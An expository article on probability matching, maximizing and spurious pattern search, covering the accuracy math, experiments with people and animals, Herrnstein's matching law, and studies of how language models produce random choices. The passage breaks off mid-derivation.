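# Probability matching and spurious rule seeking by language models when outcomes are random

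## Matching, maximizing and pattern search defined

In probability matching, a person, animal or machine facing uncertain outcomes picks each option about as often as that option succeeds. Psychologists have studied this behavior since the 1950s with simple guessing tasks, and researchers now give similar tasks to language models. Probability matching attracts attention because it usually earns less than a simpler strategy that takes no effort.

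Suppose a player predicts each toss of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, sees the result and earns a point for each correct prediction. The chance of heads is 70 percent on every toss, regardless of earlier results. Here, *random outcomes* means outcomes like these, which are independent and have fixed probabilities, so the order of past outcomes doesn't help predict the next one.

The player does best by predicting heads every time. This is *maximizing*, always choosing the option with the highest probability of success. A player who is *probability matching* predicts heads on about 70 percent of tosses and tails on the rest. A player who is *overmatching* predicts heads on more than 70 percent of tosses, but not on all of them.

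### What each strategy earns

Let p be the probability of heads, with p above one half. The maximizer is correct whenever the coin lands heads, so the expected accuracy of maximizing is p. A matcher can be correct in two ways. The matcher predicts heads and the coin lands heads, with probability p × p, or the matcher predicts tails and the coin lands tails, with probability (1−p) × (1−p). The expected accuracy of matching is therefore

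p² + (1−p)²

For the 70 percent coin, matching yields 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, or 58 percent correct predictions, while maximizing yields 70 percent. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) use this stock example to introduce their experiments with people and baboons.

The difference between the two accuracies simplifies to (1−p)(2p−1), which is positive for every p between one half and one. It is zero for a fair coin, where all strategies are equally accurate, and for a two-headed coin, where the matcher also predicts heads every time. The loss from matching peaks at 12.5 percentage points when p is 0.75, so the 70 percent coin, at 12 points, is close to the worst case.

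If a player predicts heads on a share q of tosses, the expected accuracy is (1−p) + q(2p−1), which for this coin is 0.3 + 0.4q. An overmatcher who predicts heads 85 percent of the time therefore gets 64 percent right on average. The formula holds for any rule that uses only past tosses, because the next toss is independent of them. So once we know how often a player predicts heads, we can learn nothing more about the strategy from the score.

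### Pattern search

*Pattern search* means basing the next choice on a supposed regularity in the order of past outcomes. For example, some players predict tails because they think it is due after three heads in a row. A *spurious rule* is a regularity of this kind that a person or model asserts or acts on even though the data are random.

In *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017) define patterns by how many earlier outcomes each outcome depends on. In a sequence that tends to alternate, each outcome depends on the one before it. In more complex patterns, it depends on two, three or more. The coin's tosses do not depend on earlier tosses, but the player does not know that and may separately track what followed each sequence of recent outcomes.

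Searching for patterns can lead a player to probability matching. A player who distinguishes histories of three tosses has eight of them to learn about. With histories of fourteen tosses there are 16,384, and most of those never come up twice in a game of a few hundred tosses. If the current history has occurred exactly once before and the player predicts whatever followed it then, the prediction copies a single past toss, which had a 70 percent chance of being heads. Predictions made this way are heads about 70 percent of the time, even though the player isn't trying to match that proportion. Feher da Silva and colleagues point out that "probability matching" describes average behavior and does not specify the strategy behind it. Looking for a pattern also doesn't force a player to match, since a player can watch for regularities while predicting heads on every toss, without losing accuracy.

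### Several ways to reach 70 percent

The simplest way to guess heads 70 percent of the time is independent mixing. The player makes each guess at random, with a 70 percent chance of choosing heads, and ignores all earlier tosses and guesses.

*Win-stay, lose-shift* is a different rule that repeats a choice after a success and changes it after a failure. In the coin game, this means predicting the last outcome. A player who predicted heads and was right stays with heads, and one who predicted heads and was wrong switches to tails, which is how the coin just landed. Because the predictions copy the tosses one step late, 70 percent of them are heads. A prediction is correct when two consecutive tosses agree, which happens with probability 0.49 + 0.09, again 58 percent.

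A group can also produce the 70 percent figure when none of its members are matching. If 40 percent of the players always predict heads and 60 percent guess evenly, the pooled share of heads is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Their pooled accuracy is also 58 percent. The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* gives a similar example of a café where each customer orders either tea every day or coffee every day. The average order can be half tea and half coffee even though no customer has that preference.

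The table also includes two rules that predict heads close to 70 percent of the time. Following the majority of the last three tosses produces overmatching. Predicting tails only after three heads in a row, a spurious rule based on the idea that "tails is due", produces a share of heads predictions slightly below matching. All figures are expected percentages for the 70 percent coin.

| Rule | Heads predicted | Correct | Heads predicted after heads | Heads predicted after tails |
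|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mixing | 70 | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Repeat the last outcome | 70 | 58 | 100 | 0 |
| Pooled group (40% always heads, 60% guess evenly) | 70 | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Majority of the last three | 78 | 61 | 91 | 49 |
| Tails after three heads, otherwise heads | 66 | 56 | 51 | 100 |

### Measurements that tell the strategies apart

The most direct test is to split the predictions by the previous outcome, as in the last two columns of the table. Independent mixing produces no difference between the columns. Repeating the last outcome produces the largest possible difference, and the "tails is due" rule produces a difference in the opposite direction. A small difference does not rule out pattern search, since a player may be reacting to earlier outcomes.

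Otto, Markman and Taylor (2010), in *More than One Kind of Probability Matching*, applied this idea to students who made 320 predictions of a red or green square, one of which appeared 65 percent of the time. They fitted each student's predictions with the equation

P(t) = r × outcome(t−1) + (1−r) × P(t−1)

Here P(t) is the probability of predicting green on trial t, outcome(t−1) is 1 if green appeared on the previous trial and 0 otherwise, and r is the weight on the most recent outcome. When r is 1, the student repeats the last outcome. When r is near 0, the student relies on a long running average and barely reacts to any one trial. Some students also had to count tones while predicting. The two groups matched to about the same degree, but the students who didn't count tones put more weight on the last outcome, a difference not visible in the overall shares.

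Splitting by the previous outcome does not distinguish the mixed group from independent mixing, since the two look identical in the table. Only individual data show the difference, with some players predicting heads 100 percent of the time, others near 50 percent, and none at 70. Pooling can even create a dependence that no player has. In the mixed group, the same player's next prediction is heads after 79 percent of heads predictions but after only 50 percent of tails predictions. This happens because the heads predictions come disproportionately from players who always predict heads, though it looks as if players tend to repeat their choices.

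A person's share of predictions can identify their strategy only if it is based on enough trials. Saldana and colleagues classified each person by the last 60 of 240 predictions, allowing for chance variation. They accepted shares from about 57 to 81 percent as matching a 70 percent outcome, and shares from about 37 to 63 percent as guessing evenly. A player who predicted heads 36 times out of 60, or 60 percent of the time, fits both ranges.

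Behavior within one run also matters because the average over the whole run doesn't show when a player has learned to maximize. A player who guesses evenly for 60 tosses and then predicts heads for the next 40 also ends up predicting heads on 70 percent of tosses.

### When the player sees only one reward

In the coin game, the player always finds out what the other prediction would have earned. In a *bandit task*, named after casino slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), the player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and sees only the reward of the chosen one. *Exploration* means choosing an option to learn about it, rather than exploiting what the player already knows. Because a player in a bandit task needs to explore, some choices of the worse option are sensible, at least early on.

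*Regret* measures their price. It is the expected reward lost by not choosing the best option from the start. Suppose one machine pays a point with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, so that each pull of the worse machine costs 0.4 points in expectation. A player who tries each machine ten times and then stays with the better one has a regret of 4 points, and it never grows. A player who goes on choosing the worse machine 30 percent of the time has a regret of 12 points after 100 rounds and 120 after 1,000. (Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method that sometimes also bears the name "probability matching", ties choices to the probability that an option is the best one, which is a different quantity from how often it pays.)

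### Language models as players

A *language model* is a program that takes in a text, called the *prompt*, and computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of a word). It writes by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train a model to predict text and then apply *post-training*, which consists of instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good answers) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards some outputs over others).

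Because a language model samples each answer, the same prompt can produce "heads" in one conversation and "tails" in the next. Experimenters can collect 1,000 predictions in two ways. They can start 1,000 separate conversations with the same prompt. These conversations don't affect each other, so the share of heads estimates the model's fixed probability of answering "heads" to that prompt. If the prompt contains no earlier tosses, win-stay, lose-shift cannot appear, because there are no wins or losses to respond to. Experimenters can also collect the predictions in sequence within one conversation, where each answer can depend on the earlier outcomes and the model's own earlier choices.

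The two procedures can give very different results for the same model. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked eleven models to simulate a variable that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, like the coin above. When each model produced 1,000 values in a single response, its share of ones differed from 0.7 by between almost zero and 0.16. Over 1,000 separate requests, the difference was about 0.3 for eight of the eleven. Most of those eight probably answered 1 every time, which would produce that difference, although the measure gives only the size of the error, not its direction.

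A share close to the target probability in one long response is weak evidence of random choice. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had models choose between two letters ten times, with stated probabilities and their own earlier choices in view. When the instruction called for equal probabilities, all 48 sequences from Google's Gemma 4 contained each letter exactly five times. Independent draws would do that in about 12 of 48 sequences, so the model was choosing letters to reach five of each.

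Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, looked for this kind of dependence with autocorrelation, the correlation between a sequence and the same sequence shifted by some number of steps. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for random digits and showed it all its previous digits. The ten digits came up about equally often, but the model tended to move away from its last digit. When the prompt showed only the last digit, the correlation became strong and changed sign at every step.

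When experimenters use fresh conversations, they often vary the wording of a prompt and average over the versions, which can cause the same problem as averaging over a mixed group of people. In one version of a two-player game that Foster used, the payoffs made the two actions equally attractive. Gemma 4, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, chose the action that came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts, each action was chosen half the time.

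The same difficulty arises when choices earn rewards. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), people and two models chose between A and B for 100 rounds. On a random half of the rounds, A paid 6 and B paid nothing; on the others, B paid 9 and A paid nothing. B was the maximizing choice because it paid more on average, and players had no need to explore because they saw both payoffs after every round. In an ordinary chat format, GPT-4o mini chose B on 51 percent of rounds and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 50 percent, which could be mistaken for matching or random guessing. But essentially every choice went to the option that had paid in the previous round. People chose B 65 percent of the time, and only 58 percent of their choices fitted that rule. Both models are small and long superseded, so the experiment is weak evidence about current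 ones, but it shows that an average choice rate can hide a deterministic rule.

Models can also state probabilities, and *calibration* is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. Matching and maximizing describe choices, so a model can be well calibrated and still match. In the coin game, an ideal player says "70 percent heads" before each toss and predicts heads every time. A matcher may state the same probability and err only in its choices, by predicting heads on about 70 percent of tosses instead of all of them.

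Predicting heads every time is right for a player who wants points when heads is more likely. But it is a failure when the instruction is to choose heads with probability 70 percent, or when an opponent profits from predictable play.

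## What people do when outcomes are random

Psychologists first used guessing games like the coin game to study conditioning. In 1939 Lloyd Humphreys had students watch a light and guess whether a second light would follow. For one group the second light always followed, and the students soon predicted it nearly every time. For another group it followed on a random half of the trials, and the students kept predicting it about half the time. This didn't reduce their accuracy, because either guess had an even chance of being right.

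In an experiment by Grant, Hake and Hornseth (1951), students predicted on each trial whether a second light would come on. Those who saw it come on in 75 percent of trials ended up predicting it about 75 percent of the time. Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, count this experiment among the first to show probability matching.

### Estes's learning account

William Estes proposed a theory in which people match without planning to. The player predicts heads with probability P, which changes after every toss by the same rule that Otto, Markman and Taylor fitted to their students' predictions. Heads raises P by θ(1−P) and tails lowers it by θP, where θ is the weight on the latest outcome. If heads comes up with probability p, P changes on average by pθ(1−P) − (1−p)θP = θ(p−P) per toss. P therefore tends to rise when it is below p and fall when it is above, and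 it settles around p. With the 70 percent coin, a θ of 0.05 and a starting P of 0.5, the expected value of P after 50 tosses is 0.685.

In this account, a player's predictions depend only on past outcomes, not on whether earlier predictions were right. Two implications of this fit the later evidence poorly. First, the average share of heads predictions should never exceed p, however long the game lasts, but in many experiments with feedback it does. Second, people should learn as much from watching an outcome as from predicting it, but according to Koehler and James, they improve with feedback only when they have made a prediction first.

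Nir Vulkan reviewed the early literature from an economist's point of view in 2000. Later authors cite his review for different views, including that matching is a simple mistake and that it comes from a search for patterns. They also cite it for overmatching, which Estes's rule can't produce on average.

### Payment, feedback and long training

In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* (2002), Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy tested whether people match only because the stakes are low and the game ends too soon. They gave players large payments, regular feedback and extensive training. After every 50 predictions, players saw how often they had been right and how often an "optimal strategy" would have been right. The experimenters counted a player as maximizing if they predicted the more likely outcome at least 50 times in a row.

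Six of 16 players met that criterion in a game of 300 trials, and 8 of 12 met it in a game of 1,800 trials. Shanks and colleagues concluded that payment, feedback and training all contributed, and they took the results to support rational choice theory. Koehler and James were instead struck that many players needed hundreds of trials to find the better strategy, or never found it, even though they repeatedly saw on screen that one existed.

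The criterion of 50 identical predictions in a row excludes ordinary matchers but can let heavy overmatchers through. A player who randomly predicts the likelier outcome 70 percent of the time has about a 1 in 55 million chance of making any given 50 predictions all the same way. A player who predicts it 95 percent of the time would complete such a run about once every 240 trials, so over 1,800 trials some of the eight successful players could have passed this way. The samples are also tiny, and the true rate of success after long training could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 85 percent.

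Feedback can help even when it contains no new information. Newell and Rakow (2007) told people the exact probabilities before the first prediction, yet predictions still moved further toward maximizing when people saw the outcomes than when they didn't. Koehler and James suggest this happens through operant conditioning, in which rewarded actions become more frequent. Predicting the more likely color is rewarded more often, so it becomes a stronger habit, even in someone who intends to match. Overmatching would then be a compromise between the plan to match and this habit, but there is little direct evidence for this explanation.

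Paying people doesn't by itself stop them from probability matching. In *To maximize or randomize*, Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) had people guess the outcomes of a two-way lottery for real money and found strong evidence of matching. How much people randomized depended on the payoffs.

### Expectation matching

In many later experiments, people know the odds from the start and see no outcomes until they have finished, so they can't learn during the game, but they still match. Koehler and James explain this with *expectation matching*. Someone who hears that a die has seven green faces and three red ones expects about seven greens in ten rolls. This expectation is correct and comes to mind without effort. The mistake is to predict green seven times and red three times to fit it, instead of working out the best prediction for each roll.

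Koehler and James (2009) tested this idea against pattern search in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*. They told 120 students about a bag of red and green marbles. Half of the students watched 40 marbles being drawn one by one, 30 of one color and 10 of the other. The other half heard only the totals, so they had no sequence in which to look for a pattern. The students then guessed the colors of 20 more draws, earning 50 cents for each correct guess. Some guessed draw by draw, without seeing the results. Others stated only how many times they would guess each color, so they could not act on a pattern even if they suspected one.

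To score the students, the experimenters compared the share of guesses for the common color, C, with each student's own estimate of that color's share, E:

choice index = (C − E) / (1 − E)

A student who thinks 75 percent of the marbles are green scores 0 for exact matching if they guess green on 15 of 20 draws, and 1 for maximizing if they guess green on all 20. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 46 scored exactly 0 and 14 scored 1. Neither removing the sequence nor removing the chance to order the guesses reduced matching. In a second study with 121 students and no real payment, 46 matched exactly and 11 maximized. Matching was most common among the students who saw no sequence and gave only totals, the opposite of what we would expect if people matched because they were searching for patterns, though the difference was only marginally significant.

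This is good evidence that people can match without looking for patterns. It is weaker evidence about people who learn the odds over hundreds of trials, because these students got no feedback on their guesses. The stakes were also modest. With 75 percent of marbles in one color, a maximizer could expect to earn $7.50 and a matcher $6.25.

If people match because they think about the whole series, they should match less when each guess looks like a separate event. Greta James and Derek Koehler tested this in *Banking on a Bad Bet* (2011). In their first experiment, some students made ten predictions about one game, such as rolling a ten-sided die. Others made one prediction in each of ten different games, such as drawing a ball from a bingo cage or spinning a wheel of fortune. In every game, one outcome had a 70 percent chance. Of the students who played a single game, 38 percent matched exactly,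 compared with 3 percent of those who played ten different games.

The second experiment used only dice, but gave some students ten dice with different symbols. In the third, everyone answered one of two questions and then predicted ten rolls of the same die. Some said how many times they expected each color in ten rolls, and others said which color was more likely on a single roll. The first question made matching more common, even though both questions are easy to answer correctly.

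The table lists these results alongside those from the marble studies and a game run by Koehler and James. In the game, they hid a dollar coin under either the red or the green cup in each of ten pairs, according to the roll of a 70–30 die. All three experiments in *Banking on a Bad Bet* used imaginary payments.

| Task | People | Matched exactly (%) | Always chose the likelier option (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
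| Marbles, real money | 102 | 45 | 14 |
| Marbles, imaginary money | 121 | 38 | 9 |
| Ten pairs of cups, real money | 84 | 26 | 43 |
| One game, ten times | 61 | 38 | 44 |
| Ten different games | 66 | 3 | 70 |
| One die, ten rolls | 89 | 18 | 56 |
| Ten different dice | 38 | 3 | 76 |
| One die, after a question about ten rolls | 41 | 61 | 20 |
| One die, after a question about a single roll | 42 | 38 | 48 |

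If every student had guessed each roll at random, with a 70 percent chance of choosing the more likely color, only about 27 percent would have chosen it exactly seven times. The table shows that 61 percent did. They must have been matching by filling a quota, much as Gemma 4 did when it chose each of two letters exactly five times in Foster's experiment.

Expectation matching therefore explains the short games well. It may also cause matching when people discover the odds for themselves, but James and Koehler acknowledge that this is an open question.

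### Limited deliberation

Some people do maximize, and a related explanation is that matching is the quick answer while maximizing takes some thought. If so, people who think more, or reason better, should maximize more often.

Richard West and Keith Stanovich (2003) compared matchers and maximizers in three experiments with more than 1,500 students. Some students chose among descriptions of strategies for betting on a die, and others predicted ten cards from a shuffled deck. Maximizers reported average scores about 40 to 55 points higher than matchers did on the SAT, the American college entrance test. The gap was at most about half a standard deviation, so many high scorers matched. The number of mathematics and statistics courses students had taken made no difference. Matchers were also more likely to believe that a long run of one color makes the other color more likely, which suggests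 that some of them had beliefs about the order of outcomes as well as their frequency.

Koehler and James also gave the people who played the cups game three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though ten comes to mind first. People who solved more puzzles chose the likelier cup more often, with a correlation of 0.40, and the relationship held after controlling for mathematical ability.

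Correlations like these can't show that thinking causes maximizing, but several experiments provide stronger evidence. Kogler and Kühberger (2007) had people guess the colors of five cards from a deck in which green was the most common color. They described the task to one group as a lottery and to another as a test of statistical competence, and asked the second group to reconsider their guesses. Maximizing rose from 15 to 43 percent, and matching fell from 61 to 37 percent. Discussion also seems to help. *Maximizing as satisficing* (Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which matching nearly disappeared when small groups decided together how to bet on a die with known odds.

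Many matchers recognize the better strategy when it is described to them. In the first marble study, 18 of the 46 exact matchers ranked maximizing above matching after Koehler and James described both. Only one of the 14 maximizers ranked matching higher. In a second study with the cups, the experimenters described both strategies to some people before the game and asked which would earn more. Of those people, 53 percent then chose the likelier cup every time, compared with 35 percent of those who weren't given the hint.

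So some people don't maximize simply because it doesn't occur to them, but that can't explain everyone. In the marble study, more than half of the exact matchers still didn't rank maximizing higher after reading about it. About three in ten of the people who correctly picked maximizing before the cups game then did something else. They may have wanted a chance at ten out of ten, which a maximizer gets only if the coin is under the likelier cup every time. They may also have thought that such a simple strategy couldn't be right.

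Training in statistics does not reliably stop people from randomizing. Lo and colleagues found more randomizing among people who had taken courses in probability and statistics, and among people who said they had found a pattern in the game.

### Does pattern search cause matching?

Players in these experiments often report finding a pattern. John Yellott (1969) arranged the last part of a guessing experiment so that the light came on wherever the player predicted. A player who noticed could have stayed with one side and been right every time. Players went on dividing their predictions as before, and many explained afterwards that they had finally worked out the pattern. The rules they described were spurious, because any prediction would have been correct.

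Matching could be an early, unsuccessful stage of a sensible attempt to find a pattern and do better than maximizing. If a sequence does have a pattern, a player who predicts it perfectly will choose each outcome exactly as often as it occurs. Koehler and James set out the main evidence for this account. In two experiments, players who reported more complicated rules chose the likelier option less often. In other experiments, people maximized more when the experimenter stressed that the sequence was random, or when it alternated more and so looked more random to them.

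Saldana and colleagues compared guessing tasks with two and three possible outcomes and similarly found that people matched only in the simplest tasks with two outcomes and maximized in more complex ones. This fits the idea that people stop searching for a pattern when it gets too hard, though a third option also makes it harder to keep to a quota of guesses for each outcome.

Evidence also comes from patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected to treat epilepsy. Wolford, Miller and Gazzaniga (2000) found that these patients tended to match when the left hemisphere controlled the guesses and came closer to maximizing when the right hemisphere did. They attributed the difference to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that forms hypotheses about events. The result is surprising if maximizing reflects better reasoning, because the disconnected right hemisphere is poor at problem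 solving, as Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence* explains. But Miller and Valsangkar-Smyth (2005), in *Probability matching in the right hemisphere*, repeated the test with pictures of faces, which the right hemisphere processes especially well, and found matching there too. They tested only one patient, but the result makes it hard to attribute matching to a single interpreter on the left, and studies of so few people provide only weak evidence in any case.

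#### Are matchers better at finding real patterns?

Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, tested the idea more directly. They had people predict a random sequence, noted who matched and who maximized, and then switched to a sequence with a repeating pattern. The matchers were more likely to discover the pattern. By this reasoning, some matching is "smart" because, although it lowers accuracy when outcomes are random, it comes from staying alert to regularities that do exist in many places outside the laboratory.

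Gaissmaier and Schooler also found that some players in these experiments seemed to follow win-stay, lose-shift rather than search for patterns. In one experiment, these players had low working memory capacity, meaning they could hold less information in mind at once. Following win-stay, lose-shift gives a player no particular advantage in discovering a long pattern.

The retest in Schulze and colleagues' 2020 study gave weaker support. The participants were 81 people playing alone and 27 groups of three. Everyone made 288 predictions of a random sequence, in which one outcome appeared two thirds of the time, and 288 predictions of a sequence that repeated the same 12 outcomes. Half of the players did the random part first. Gaissmaier was one of the experimenters, so the retest was not an attempt by critics to refute the earlier claim.

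When the experimenters divided players at the median by how closely they had matched in the random part, the closer matchers were not significantly better at predicting the pattern. A Bayesian analysis favored no difference by about five to one. Most players who found the pattern had chosen the likelier option on 70 to 90 percent of random trials, more often than a matcher would. Players who guessed close to evenly did worse, as did players who maximized, but this curved relation explained only about 9 percent of the variation in pattern accuracy. Some variety in choices seems to go with finding patterns, but exact matching has no clear advantage.

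Maximizing did have a disadvantage in this experiment. By the end of the patterned part, 7 of the 27 groups were choosing the likelier option every time and getting two thirds right, when they could have got everything right. Five of the seven had started with the random part. In recordings of the discussions, groups that missed the pattern talked more about maximizing as a way to earn a decent amount, which suggests they had settled for a strategy that was good enough. They might have described it just as confidently if the sequence had been random.

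The recordings also weaken the claim that searching leads to matching. All but two groups mentioned that the outcomes might follow a pattern or system, and every group tried to find one. Groups that maximized mentioned this possibility about as often as groups that didn't. If nearly everyone searches but only some match, searching alone can't explain who matches.

#### Why the distraction evidence failed

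For a while, the best evidence that searching for patterns causes matching came from an experiment that distracted people. Wolford and colleagues (2004) had people remember verbal material while predicting outcomes, which should have left them less capacity to look for patterns, and they did maximize more. This result was also a problem for the theory of limited deliberation, which implies that distracted people should fall back on matching. However, each condition had only ten people.

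Schulze, James and colleagues (2019), in *Probability matching does not decrease under cognitive load*, repeated the test after publishing their plan in advance. They found no reliable effect of distraction, and in many of their analyses the data favored no effect. *Searching for Patterns in Random Sequences*, an entry in the replication atlas of the open-science group FORRT, lists this as the only recorded replication of the 2004 experiment. The failed replication removes a main piece of evidence for pattern search, but it doesn't support the rival theory, since distraction didn't increase matching either.

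Choosing a strategy and carrying it out take different kinds of effort. It may take thought to see that maximizing is best, but after that the player only has to keep pressing the same button. A matcher may think of the strategy without effort but then have to keep count of their choices. Schulze and Newell (2016) found in *Taking the easy way out* that distracted people maximized less when maximizing took more effort to carry out. A distraction experiment can't show which strategy needs more thought unless it controls for the effort of carrying each one out.

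#### Which comes first

Koehler and James suggest that matching may lead people to search for patterns, rather than the reverse. Someone who has decided on seven greens and three reds still has to put them in order, and so may start looking for a pattern. Nobody had tested this idea when they proposed it. It would explain the complicated rules that matchers report and their success with real patterns in the first experiments. Koehler and James also object that a player can maximize while searching for a pattern.

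That objection is less persuasive if the player compares the present with similar moments in the past. *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (Hochman) reports that people's choices between rewards fitted a model in which they pick whatever paid best after the same recent outcomes. The model fitted best when it used the last four outcomes. Such a player may match until they have seen enough similar cases. With the 70 percent coin, four heads in a row precede about one toss in four, but four tails in a row precede only about one in 123. A player who remembers everything therefore learns quite soon to predict heads regularly after common sequences, but takes much longer to do so after rare ones. Their overall share of heads predictions then rises gradually from matching toward maximizing, as it often does in long experiments.

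In theory, then, searching for patterns can produce matching, but that doesn't show how much of the observed matching it causes. Feher da Silva and colleagues fitted a learning model to people's predictions and concluded that exploration and recency, the tendency to give recent outcomes too much weight, did more to keep people from maximizing than pattern search did. Their model describes learning from rewards, so their result doesn't rule out plans like those in the cups game. But for games with feedback, it is a reason to doubt that pattern search is the main cause of matching, even though most players seem to search for patterns.

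### How much matching remains

In the second study with cups, people who got no hint most often chose the likelier color either seven times out of ten or all ten times. Their average of 7.9 can make this look like mild overmatching.

A good deal of matching still appears in individual results. In the plain versions of the short games, without separate dice or leading questions, between 18 and 45 percent of people matched exactly. Pooling people's results can't explain these figures, because the experimenters classified each person separately. Slow learning can't explain them either, because people knew the odds or had just seen a sample of marbles. But the figures don't support a fixed human rate of matching, because they depend heavily on how the experimenter presents the game, and nearly all the people were university students.

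Time matters more in long games with feedback. Most players in the 300-trial experiment of Shanks and colleagues never produced a run of 50 maximizing choices, while most players in the 1,800-trial experiment did. The four who didn't weren't necessarily matching, since someone who predicts the likelier outcome 85 percent of the time would usually fail to produce such a run. After long practice, probably only a minority of people match exactly, and a larger number overmatch or switch to maximizing late. The groups of 12 and 16 players are too small to estimate either share precisely.

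## What animals do, and where matching pays

Some animals do better than people at guessing games with fixed odds. Saldana and colleagues had 20 Guinea baboons choose between two colored shapes on a touchscreen. One shape was correct on 70 percent of trials and the other on 30 percent. A correct touch earned a pellet of wheat, and a wrong one brought a green screen and a three-second wait. The baboons roughly matched in their first 240 choices but switched to maximizing during the next 240. By the end of 2,400 choices, all 20 were maximizing.

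People did the same task for two cents per correct choice. Only 5 of 20 people were maximizing by the end of 240 trials, and only 13 of 39 were by the end of a 480-trial version. The baboons had many more trials in total, but people did worse than them even in the first 480. This gap appeared only with two shapes, and people did about as well as the baboons with three. Saldana and colleagues attribute the gap to people's search for patterns, but a pellet of food may also matter more to a baboon than two cents does to a person.

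### Species and training procedure

In older experiments, according to the same paper, monkeys and rats tended to maximize, while pigeons, fish and cockroaches matched. In 1961 Behrend and Bitterman, in *Probability-Matching in the Fish*, named only one species besides humans with clear evidence of matching, a fish called the African mouthbreeder. Bitterman later classified animals' performance as "ratlike" or "fishlike", which in these tasks meant maximizing or matching.

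However, a single species could fit both labels. Macphail (1987) recounts that pigeons were ratlike when the odds depended on position and fishlike when they depended on something visual, such as color. Not all fish match exactly, either. When goldfish received electric shocks on one side of a tank in 80 percent of trials and on the other side in 20 percent, they overmatched, choosing the safer side more than 80 percent of the time.

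The training procedure matters too. Many early experiments used *correction*, in which an animal that chooses wrongly can then make the right choice and collect the food before the next trial. The abstract of *Further Experiments on Probability-Matching in the Pigeon* (Graf, Bullock and Bitterman, 1964), reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club, reports that pigeons matched with correction and maximized without it. When the odds depended on position, they only maximized.

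With correction, every trial ends in food, so an animal that first chooses wrongly loses only a little time and effort. When Saldana and colleagues added correction, only 2 of the 13 baboons that completed the experiment were still maximizing at the end, while correction made no difference to people. The other baboons didn't match either. Most began touching the same side of the screen whatever shape was there, which made their choices of shape look random. An animal that matches under correction may therefore be able to maximize when it would lose food by choosing wrongly.

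Monkeys also tend to pick the better option when the difference is large. The review *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes rhesus monkeys that chose between identical doses of cocaine, one of which they received only half or a quarter of the times they worked for it. They consistently chose the more reliable option. That choice is easier than 70 against 30, so it is weaker evidence of how they would handle the coin game.

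### Herrnstein's matching law

Animals also match in a different sense. Under the law that Richard Herrnstein proposed in 1961, an animal's choices match the rewards it has obtained from each option, not the probability that each option gives a reward. Writers often confuse this with probability matching. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011), for example, uses "Herrnstein's law" as another name for probability matching.

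In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response*, Herrnstein let three hungry pigeons peck at a red key and a white key. Each key had its own timer, which made food available at varying intervals. The food then stayed available until the bird pecked that key. In one condition the average interval was 2.25 minutes on one key and 4.5 minutes on the other, so about two thirds of the food came from the first. For 1.5 seconds after a bird switched keys, no peck could produce food.

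The birds' share of pecks on a key came within about 8 percentage points of the share of food they got from it. Writing B for the number of responses to each option and R for the number of rewards obtained from it, the matching law is

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

The delay after switching was important. Without it, two birds that got about 66 percent of their food from one key gave it only 50 and 56 percent of their pecks. Later experiments often found similar deviations. Rats in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* substantially undermatched, meaning that their responses were more evenly divided than their rewards. (In this literature, "overmatching" likewise refers to the share of rewards obtained, not to the probability of success.)

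#### Why the law fits rewards that wait

On Herrnstein's schedules, pecking a key faster hardly increases the food it provides, because a timer determines when food becomes available. Suppose a bird makes 3,000 pecks an hour and visits both keys often enough to collect nearly all the food, about 27 rewards an hour from one key and 13 from the other. If it divides its pecks evenly, the richer key yields food about once in 56 pecks and the poorer one about once in 112. As the bird moves pecks to the richer key, the food per peck falls there and rises on the other key. At 2,000 and 1,000 pecks, both keys yield food about once in 75 pecks. The bird then has no reason to shift further, and its pecks are divided between the keys in the same proportion as its rewards.

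Herrnstein arrived at the law differently. He suggested that a pigeon pecks each key at a rate proportional to the food from that key, without comparing the two keys.

Visiting the poorer option also makes sense because food may have collected there. Suppose that before each round, food appears at an empty site A with probability 0.3 and at an empty site B with probability 0.1, and waits until the animal comes. An animal that always chooses A gets 0.30 rewards per round. The chance of finding food at B, n rounds after the last visit, is

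1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance that food is waiting at B is 10 percent after one round but 34 percent after four, which is better than the chance of finding food on another visit to A. An animal that goes to B every fifth round gets an average of 0.364 food rewards per round. It makes 80 percent of its visits to A and gets 77 percent of its food there, which is close to matching. Even an animal that chooses at random, with a 75 percent chance of choosing A each time, averages 0.35.

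Monkeys in *Primate prefrontal neurons signal economic risk* faced a similar problem, in which an object's chance of giving a reward rose each time they passed it over and dropped back after they chose it. An efficient strategy is to keep choosing the object with the higher starting chance, and take the other only when its chance has risen above that. In the example with sites A and B, this rule means visiting B every fourth round, which yields almost as much reward as visiting it every fifth. The visits are worthwhile because of their timing, so an animal can come close to matching without randomizing.

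#### What the law implies for fixed odds

In the coin game, or with the baboons' shapes, neglecting an option doesn't make it more likely to pay. If the options succeed with fixed probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected rewards are R₁ = p₁B₁ and R₂ = p₂B₂. Putting these into the matching law gives

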